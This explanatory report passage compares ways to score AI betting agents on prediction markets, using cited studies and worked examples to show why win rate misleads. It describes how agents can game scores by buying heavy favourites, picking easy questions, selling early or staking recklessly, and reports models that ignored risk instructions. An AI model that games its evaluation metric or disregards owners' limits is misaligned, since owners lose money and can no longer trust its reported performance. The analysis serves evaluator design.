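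In the master's thesis *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) made a similar comparison on Polymarket. The thesis combined the market price with forecasts from several language models, using a statistical method that learned how much weight to give each. At three stages in the life of each market, the trading rule bought one Yes contract if the combined forecast was above the price and one No contract otherwise.

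The rule made $15.58 when Halldórsson tested it on the same markets used to set the weights. Leaving each market out of the calculation of its own weights cut the profit to $1.10. Buying whichever side cost more than 50 cents earned almost four times as much.

Both profits are small for about 160 purchases. One contract that settles the other way changes the total by a dollar, so three would close the gap between the two strategies. The comparison shows that the language models added nothing reliable to the market price, but it gives little reason to think that buying favourites is a good strategy. It also shows how misleading it is to test a trading rule on the data that produced it.

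KellyBench included a bettor that staked 5% of its bankroll on the favourite each time. Grady and colleagues plotted its results on a chart but did not list its return.

Grok won 67.3% of its World Cup bets, while the favourites in the same markets won 68.3% of the time. An owner who sees an AI agent win two-thirds of its bets should therefore check how often the favourites in those markets won.

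### Simulated and live trading

Simulations usually make trading look more profitable than it is, because recorded offers do not change when an agent buys and no other trader can take an offer first. For *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) built a detailed simulator from Kalshi's records. It charges fees and makes an agent's offers wait in a queue, but they acknowledge that it leaves out delays, some exchange rules and other traders' reactions.

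Bet size also affects profit. PolyBench's main results assume stakes of up to $10. When Cheng and colleagues raised the maximum to $1,000, the agents used up the cheapest offers and had to pay more for the rest. The higher cost eliminated Gemini's profit, while MiMo's held up better until stakes passed about $500.

These problems reduce profit much more than win rate, as does the extra cent that people pay when they copy Polymarket accounts. An owner who used win rate to compare a simulation with live trading would not notice the drop in profit.

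Grady and colleagues used odds from the middle of the range that bookmakers offered, which put the agents at a disadvantage because a bettor who shopped around could have done better. However, the season had finished before the test, so the models may have learned some of the results in training. The researchers told the models to follow fixed rules instead of memory, and found no sign that they cheated.

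Arora and Malpani's own test shows why total losses can mislead. They ran a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, on four Kalshi events from January 2026. It lost $110.62, while an agent that traded at random lost only $5.13. But the language model traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent only 83, so the language model lost less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2). Its mistake was trading so much without an edge, despite instructions to be conservative.

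Live trading avoids the problem of simulated prices. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that all six models Zhang and colleagues tested on Kalshi lost money, between 16% and 31% over 57 days. The models often ignored written advice about risk, and only limits built into the software restrained them, such as a cap of 15% on the share of their money in any one market. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging month-long live trial on Kalshi, but note that forecasters whose probabilities are more accurate than the market's often fail to profit from them.

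Consumers can now use AI agents to trade event contracts. In September 2026, the investing app Public launched a service for this with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, Fortune). A customer tells the AI what strategy to follow, and the AI turns this into fixed rules, such as buying a contract when its odds change. The customer must approve the rules before they run, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

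Fixed rules prevent an agent from drifting towards heavy favourites as it learns from its own wins, but the customer can still drift that way. A customer who tries several strategies and keeps the one with the highest win rate may approve a rule that buys contracts like F.

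## What to score instead of win rate

An evaluator can replace win rate with one of several measures that take the price into account and correctly rank contract L above contract F. But an agent can exploit most of these too, for example by staking everything on one bet or answering only easy questions, so an evaluator needs more than one measure.

The table applies the main candidates to the two contracts, where p is the true probability and q is the price. It assumes the agent knows p. Where stake size matters, the agent puts 5% of its bankroll on each bet.

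| Measure | Formula | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | p | 95% | 36% |
| Expected profit per contract | p − q | −1 cent | +6 cents |
| Growth of the bankroll per bet | expected change in its logarithm | −0.06% | +0.69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.2304 |
| Score gap over the market | (p − q)² | 0.0001 | 0.0036 |
| Manipulation-proof measure | given below | −0.07% | +0.11% |

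Only win rate and the Brier score favour F.

### Expected profit

Expected profit is the simplest replacement. Nobody observes p, so in practice an evaluator averages the profits that the agent actually made.

Scoring by expected profit gives an agent no reason to avoid staking everything. A dollar bet on L returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that maximises expected profit bets its whole bankroll every time. Five such bets in a row multiply its average wealth by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. But the agent loses everything unless it wins all five, which happens 0.6% of the time (0.36⁵) and leaves it with 411 times what it started with.

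Fixing the stake removes most of this problem. If every bet is $1 and the bankroll is large, the agent earns the most by taking every bet with p above q and refusing the rest, which is what its owner wants.

Dividing profit by the amount staked is less helpful because, like win rate, it rewards agents for skipping profitable bets. An agent that earns 20% on contracts like L would refuse other bets that earn 10%, since they would lower its average. Total profit doesn't have this problem, but it favours agents with more money, so an evaluator who compares totals should give every agent the same bankroll.

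### Growth of the bankroll

Kelly staking deals with ruin directly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its bankroll never bets everything on an uncertain outcome. The fraction of the bankroll that it stakes on a contract is

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

For L this is 0.06/0.70, or 8.6%. A win then multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.914, for an average growth of 0.83% per bet. At that rate the bankroll doubles in about 84 bets. For F the formula gives a negative number, so the agent should not buy. It would instead stake about 1% of its bankroll on the opposite contract, which costs 4 cents and wins 5% of the time.

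An evaluator can use the same quantity as a score by adding up the changes in the logarithm of the bankroll, as KellyBench does. Grady and colleagues also give a formula that shows where the growth comes from. If the agent believes the probability is r and stakes accordingly, its average growth on a yes/no contract is

p log(r/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

Before fees, a Kelly bettor's growth rate equals its advantage over the market in logarithmic score. The rate is positive when the agent's probability is closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

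Kelly staking is fragile because the agent does not know p and has to use r in the formula instead. If r is too high, the agent stakes too much. The table shows the effect of overestimating the 36% chance of winning on contracts like L. Half Kelly means staking half the amount the formula gives.

| Agent's estimate | Full Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Half Kelly stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
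| 36% (correct) | 8.6% | +0.83% | 4.3% | +0.63% |
| 42% | 17.1% | +0.08% | 8.6% | +0.83% |
| 45% | 21.4% | −0.84% | 10.7% | +0.78% |

An agent that puts L's chance at 45% correctly sees that the contract is underpriced, and its average profit is positive. But it bets so much that its bankroll will typically shrink by more than half over a hundred bets. Betting half the Kelly stake would have protected the bankroll, but it reduces growth by about a quarter when the estimate is correct.

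Errors in the estimated probability change the stake even more for heavy favourites, because the denominator 1 − q is small. If an agent thinks F wins 97% of the time when the true figure is 95%, the formula gives a stake of 25% of its bankroll. The agent would win 95% of those bets, but its bankroll would shrink by about 0.45% per bet.

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who built a computer betting system for Hong Kong racing, used it to allow for errors in his estimates. He also combined his model's probabilities with the public's and limited his bets because large ones shortened his odds.

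The formula assumes one bet at a time. An agent that applied it separately to 20 contracts like L would try to stake 171% of its bankroll, and if the contracts depended on the same event, it could lose everything at once. An evaluator who scores growth should therefore also check how much the agent has at risk on related bets, because that risk won't lower the growth rate until the bets lose.

### Honest probabilities and easy questions

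An evaluator can avoid the problem of stakes by scoring the agent's probabilities. This works only if the score rewards honesty, and some natural scores do not, such as the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better on this score, so an agent that believes L has a 36% chance should exaggerate and report zero, which gives an expected score of 0.36 instead of the 0.46 it would expect from reporting 36%.

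Counting correct picks is better than that, but still weak. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show that this method is proper but not strictly proper. Every report on L below 50% picks No and earns the same score, so an agent that believes L is unlikely can exaggerate its confidence without scoring any worse than if it reported honestly.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, correct the common belief that counting mistakes is an improper way to score forecasts, though they agree that it has serious limitations. They also show that it is closely related to scoring the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. An agent scored on that difference does best by rounding its belief to zero or one, and scoring the rounded forecasts amounts to counting mistakes.

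The Brier score is strictly proper, so the agent does best by reporting exactly what it believes. A developer can build it into the training reward, as Damani and colleagues did. However, the score only encourages honesty on the questions the agent answers, and an agent that can choose its questions can improve its average by picking those with nearly certain answers. A forecaster who knows the true probability gets an average score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss. The agent therefore still has an incentive to forecast F rather than L, as it does under win rate.

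Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this can discourage even a perfect forecaster. If a forecaster's average score is p(1 − p), answering a question with a probability between p and 1 − p can be expected to worsen that average, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average score of 0.09 who gives L a 36% chance will score 0.13 at best, so the average will get worse whatever happens.

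The simplest fix is to make every agent answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only then, because some questions are harder than others. Betting agents usually choose their own markets, so an evaluator needs another way to allow for difficulty.

### The score gap over the market

The market's price provides that allowance, since it is itself a forecast of the same event. The score gap is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the gap on one question is

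(q − y)² − (r − y)².

For a forecaster who knows the true probability, the average gap is (p − q)², which is 0.0001 on F and 0.0036 on L. An agent gets no credit for agreeing with the market that a heavy favourite will probably win. The gap on F comes only from the difference between the agent's 95% and the market's 96%.

The evaluator should add up the gaps instead of averaging them, so that every improvement on the market counts in the agent's favour. An agent with an average gap of 0.0036 would lower that average by forecasting F, even though its forecast there is better than the market's. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this problem affects any average of relative scores. They say good forecasters typically average 0.05 or more, but a forecaster who knows that an event will not happen gains only 0.0025 if the crowd gives it a 5% chance.

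The choice of baseline also matters. Some forecasting platforms compare each person's score with the average score of the other forecasters. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 40%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.50, while someone who copied the crowd's average forecast of 30% would score 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.10 and 0.09. Copying therefore beats the average score by 0.01 either way, without knowing anything about the event. If the baseline is the market's price instead, an agent that copies the price has a gap of zero.

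A fair comparison with the market price depends on recording that price when the agent makes its forecast. Otherwise, the agent could beat an old price by copying a newer one. In a market with few traders, it might also make a small purchase that pushes the price away from the truth and then be compared with the distorted price.

Dividing the gap by the market's score turns it into a percentage improvement, but can reward an agent for misreporting its beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. On a single question like L, an agent that believes the probability is 36% would get its best expected ratio by reporting about 9%. The distortion becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but subtraction alone avoids it altogether.

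The score gap's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. If an agent always forecasts 36% on contracts priced at 30 cents, the total gap is positive only if more than 33% of them win, because 33% is halfway between the forecast and the price. The agent makes a profit if more than 30% win. Under the test used earlier, an evaluator would need about 1,540 independent forecasts to show a positive gap, compared with about 370 bets to show a profit.

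### Turning a better forecast into profit

A score gap measures forecasts, while an owner usually wants money. Gu and colleagues connect the two with a betting strategy for each proper score. For the Brier score and a yes/no contract, the agent buys a number of contracts proportional to r − q, its disagreement with the price. If r is below q, it buys No. Its profit then splits into three parts:

profit = score gap + divergence − trading cost.

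The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. For the Brier score, it is (r − q)². The trading cost is the extra amount the agent pays on a large order once the order has used up the cheapest offers.

Suppose the agent buys 200 × (r − q) contracts, which scales the score gap and the divergence by 100. If it correctly gives L a 36% chance, it buys 12 contracts and expects a profit of 12 × 6 = 72 cents before costs. The score gap and the divergence each contribute 36 cents.

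If the agent instead believes that L has a 50% chance, it buys 40 contracts, and its expected profit is $2.40. But its forecast is worse than the market's, because the true chance of 36% is closer to the market's 30% than to the agent's 50%. The score gap contributes −$1.60 to the expected profit and the divergence contributes +$4.00. An agent can therefore make money with a worse score than the market, as long as its forecast is on the same side of the price as the true chance.

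Since the divergence is never negative, an agent that scores better than the market and uses this strategy makes a profit on average, provided the trading cost is no larger than the divergence. The split also holds for actual results, so if an agent's Brier score was better than the market's over a year, this strategy would have made money that year before trading costs.

Gu and colleagues also prove that a score is strictly proper if and only if some betting strategy, ignoring trading costs, makes money on average for every forecaster who differs from the market and scores at least as well. Counting correct picks fails this test. An agent that gives L a 36% chance and a market that gives it 30% both pick No, so they always get the same score, whether the true chance is 36%, where buying Yes makes money on average, or 25%, where it loses money.

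The betting strategy also has to match the score. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, in which the agent's probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%, the market's are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the true ones are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both forecasts are terrible, but the agent has the slightly better Brier score. The agent would lose 28% of its money on average with Kelly staking, but would make a profit with the Brier strategy. Kelly growth depends on the log score, and the agent's log score is far worse than the market's because it gave only 4% to an outcome that happens 80% of the time. Gu and colleagues nevertheless present the loss as a failure of Kelly staking.

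In a real market, the agent should sometimes stay out because of the gap between buying and selling prices. If Yes costs 32 cents and No costs 72, the agent has no reason to buy either when its forecast is between 28% and 32%. Fees matter most when the forecast is close to the price. An agent that correctly gives a 30-cent contract a 32% chance would buy four contracts on the scale above and expect to make 8 cents before paying Kalshi a total taker fee of 6 cents.

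### Tests on AI forecasts and on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues tested the strategy on 94,453 forecasts that 18 versions of AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They used the buying and selling prices from the time of each forecast, but assumed the agents' purchases would not move those prices. In the table, the score gap and divergence are in percentage points of the money spent, and B marks one of several prompts they tried with a model.

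| Model | From score gap | From divergence | Return, Brier strategy | Return, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | +2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | +4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | +3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% | −2.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% | −3.5% |

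Five of the 18 versions had a better Brier score than the market, and each returned between 26% and 39% with the Brier strategy. Of the 13 with worse scores, only GPT-5.5 (B) made a statistically significant profit. Beating the market's score was therefore a good guide to which models could make money, but a poorer guide to how much they could make. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with the same Brier advantage but different patterns of disagreement with the market, and the forecasters' returns ranged from 38% to 49%.

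For the models that beat the market, staking in proportion to the disagreement earned much more than staking the same amount on every contract. Full Kelly staking lost nearly everything for 17 of the 18 versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol it returned about 1,250%, but the uncertainty range was enormous and included near-total loss. The test may make Kelly staking look worse than it is, because Gu and colleagues allowed stakes larger than the bankroll, which the formula never recommends for a single contract.

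Some of the most profitable groups of bets had very low win rates. In an earlier set of forecasts, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally disagreed with the market by 70 to 90 percentage points. They won only 10.5% of those bets but made a return of 198%. For example, the market price implied that Dallas was almost certain to get more than two inches of rain in January 2026, while Gemini gave it a 22% chance. A No contract cost about 5 cents and paid a dollar. There were few such bets, so the size of the return is unreliable, but an agent scored on win rate would have avoided them all.

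Gu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 $200 of real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent updated its forecasts every two hours and adjusted its positions as prices changed, so it often sold before settlement. It traded in 129 markets and paid $26.31 in fees.

It won 50.9% of its trades and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The win rate doesn't indicate either return.

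One trade shows how Gemini made money. A contract would pay if the American president signed at least one executive order between 19 and 25 April. The market price implied a 66% chance, but a widely reported order dated from 18 April, a day too early to count, so Gemini lowered its forecast to 31% and bought No at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and Gemini made $19.23 on the market in total.

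The trial shows that the strategy can work with real prices and fees, but it is weak evidence of a lasting advantage. Even with only $200 to invest, the agent filled 236 of its 396 orders, and a larger trader would probably have had more trouble buying at those prices. Luck probably contributed to the return. Gu and colleagues attribute 72 percentage points of the return to the score gap and only 8 to the divergence. For a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right, the two would be equal on average. Gu and colleagues also left out one market because its rules did not say which ranking would decide the result. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that skilled forecasters can profit there. The researchers describe the trial as a test of feasibility and warn against treating it as trading advice.

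### A measure designed to resist manipulation

Fund managers pose the same problem as betting agents, because investors judge them by a number that they can learn to inflate. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, looked for a measure that a manager without special knowledge could not improve by changing strategy. The version published in 2007 shows that popular measures are easy to game even when trading costs are high, and derives the form that a manipulation-proof measure must take.

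Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, explains how managers can game the Sharpe ratio. They can sell options, as Lo's invented fund did. A manager who has been lucky early in the year can also protect the ratio by moving into safe assets, much as an agent with a perfect win rate can protect it by no longer betting.

The manipulation-proof measure is

Θ = ln(average of gₜ^(1 − ρ)) / ((1 − ρ)Δt),

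where gₜ is the fund's growth factor in period t divided by that of a safe asset, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. Rácz lists the properties that make it hard to game. It rises with every return, so real gains always help. It penalises large losses more than it rewards equal gains, so added risk is not free. And each period contributes separately, so a manager cannot improve the score by changing the level of risk after a lucky start.

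Goetzmann and colleagues used values of ρ from 2 to 4. The first table in this section used ρ = 3, with each bet counted as one period and no interest. At a stake of 5% of the bankroll, F scored −0.07% and L scored +0.11%. Staking the whole bankroll on either contract would score minus infinity after the first loss.

The choice of ρ strongly affects which stakes score well. As ρ approaches 1, the measure becomes the average growth rate that Kelly staking maximises. At 2, full Kelly staking scores exactly zero, the same as not betting. For L, the growth factors are 1.2 and 0.914, and 0.36/1.2 + 0.64/0.914 = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1, whose logarithm is zero. At 3, full Kelly staking on L scores −0.78%. An evaluator who sets ρ to 2 or 3 therefore favours much smaller bets than Kelly's. The evaluator should choose ρ to match the losses that the owner can accept.

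Luck can also distort a manipulation-proof measure, because the measure can penalise only the losses in the record. An agent that stakes 5% of its bankroll on contracts like F has a 36% chance of winning its first 20 bets. If it does, it will score +0.21%, almost twice the long-run score for L. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* established, for pay schemes, that there is a limit to what past returns can reveal, which is a reason to look at positions as well.

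A suspiciously smooth record can be a warning. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio", developed by Stephen Brown and others, that compares a fund's average return with its variance. It was above 150 for 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical checks flagged 27 of those 34 for possible manipulation. An agent that has won 20 equal bets on F in a row has zero variance and an infinite ratio. A high ratio cannot prove manipulation, but an evaluator can use it to decide whose positions to examine first.

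### When only first place pays

A sound score can still produce bad behaviour if the evaluator rewards only the top-ranked agent. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better Brier score only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, her expected score gets worse, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

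The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prize-winning top five. Sempere and Lawsen add that such contests discourage forecasters from sharing information, because doing so helps their rivals.

The same thing happens when an evaluator ranks betting agents by profit and keeps only the best. Suppose 500 agents each bet all their money on each of five contracts like L, one after another, and all the contracts are independent. There is a 95% chance that at least one agent survives with 411 times its starting money. A survivor will finish far ahead of every careful agent, but an evaluator who copies it will adopt a strategy that fails 99.4% of the time.

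Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance can be one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. The forecaster who believes 80% would then have a 50.5% chance of winning if she said 80% and a 49.4% chance if she said 95%.

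Honest forecasting gives an agent its best chance of winning this lottery, but the winner is still almost random. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each event and give the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability of picking the best forecaster approaches 1. An evaluator who does not need a single winner can more simply reward every agent according to its own score.

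### What a report on a betting agent should show

Win rate is useful when a report compares it with the break-even rate in each price band. Suppose an agent makes 100 bets on contracts like F and 100 on contracts like L, and its results match the true probabilities.

| Price band | Bets | Win rate | Break-even rate | Difference | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–99 cents | 100 | 95% | 96% | −1 point | −$1 |
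| 25–35 cents | 100 | 36% | 30% | +6 points | +$6 |
| All bets | 200 | 65.5% | 63% | +2.5 points | +$5 |

The total looks good, and only the breakdown by price band shows that the agent should stop buying favourites. But 100 bets per band are too few to be sure. The standard error of the win rate is about two percentage points in the top band and five in the lower one, so the report should also give the number of independent events and a margin of error.

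An agent can raise its win rate by selling as soon as it is slightly ahead. To avoid rewarding this, the report can score each purchase by how the contract settled, even if the agent had already sold it. Then the unskilled agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 55 would be right about 50% of the time instead of 91%. Any skill at timing its sales will still show up in its profit.

The report should give profit after fees, both in dollars and as a share of the starting bankroll. A $50 gain is a 50% return for an agent that started with $100, but 0.5% for one that started with $10,000. If the agent states probabilities, the report should also give its total score gap, which helps to separate good forecasts from lucky bets.

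The report should then state the most the agent could lose on its current positions, with contracts that depend on the same event added together. For 20 contracts like F on a single event, that is $19.20, which a table of past wins would not show.

Open positions should be valued at the price the agent could get by selling them today, not the price it paid. If an agent holds ten contracts that it bought at 96 cents and buyers now offer only 40, it has lost $5.60, although none of them has yet counted against its win rate.
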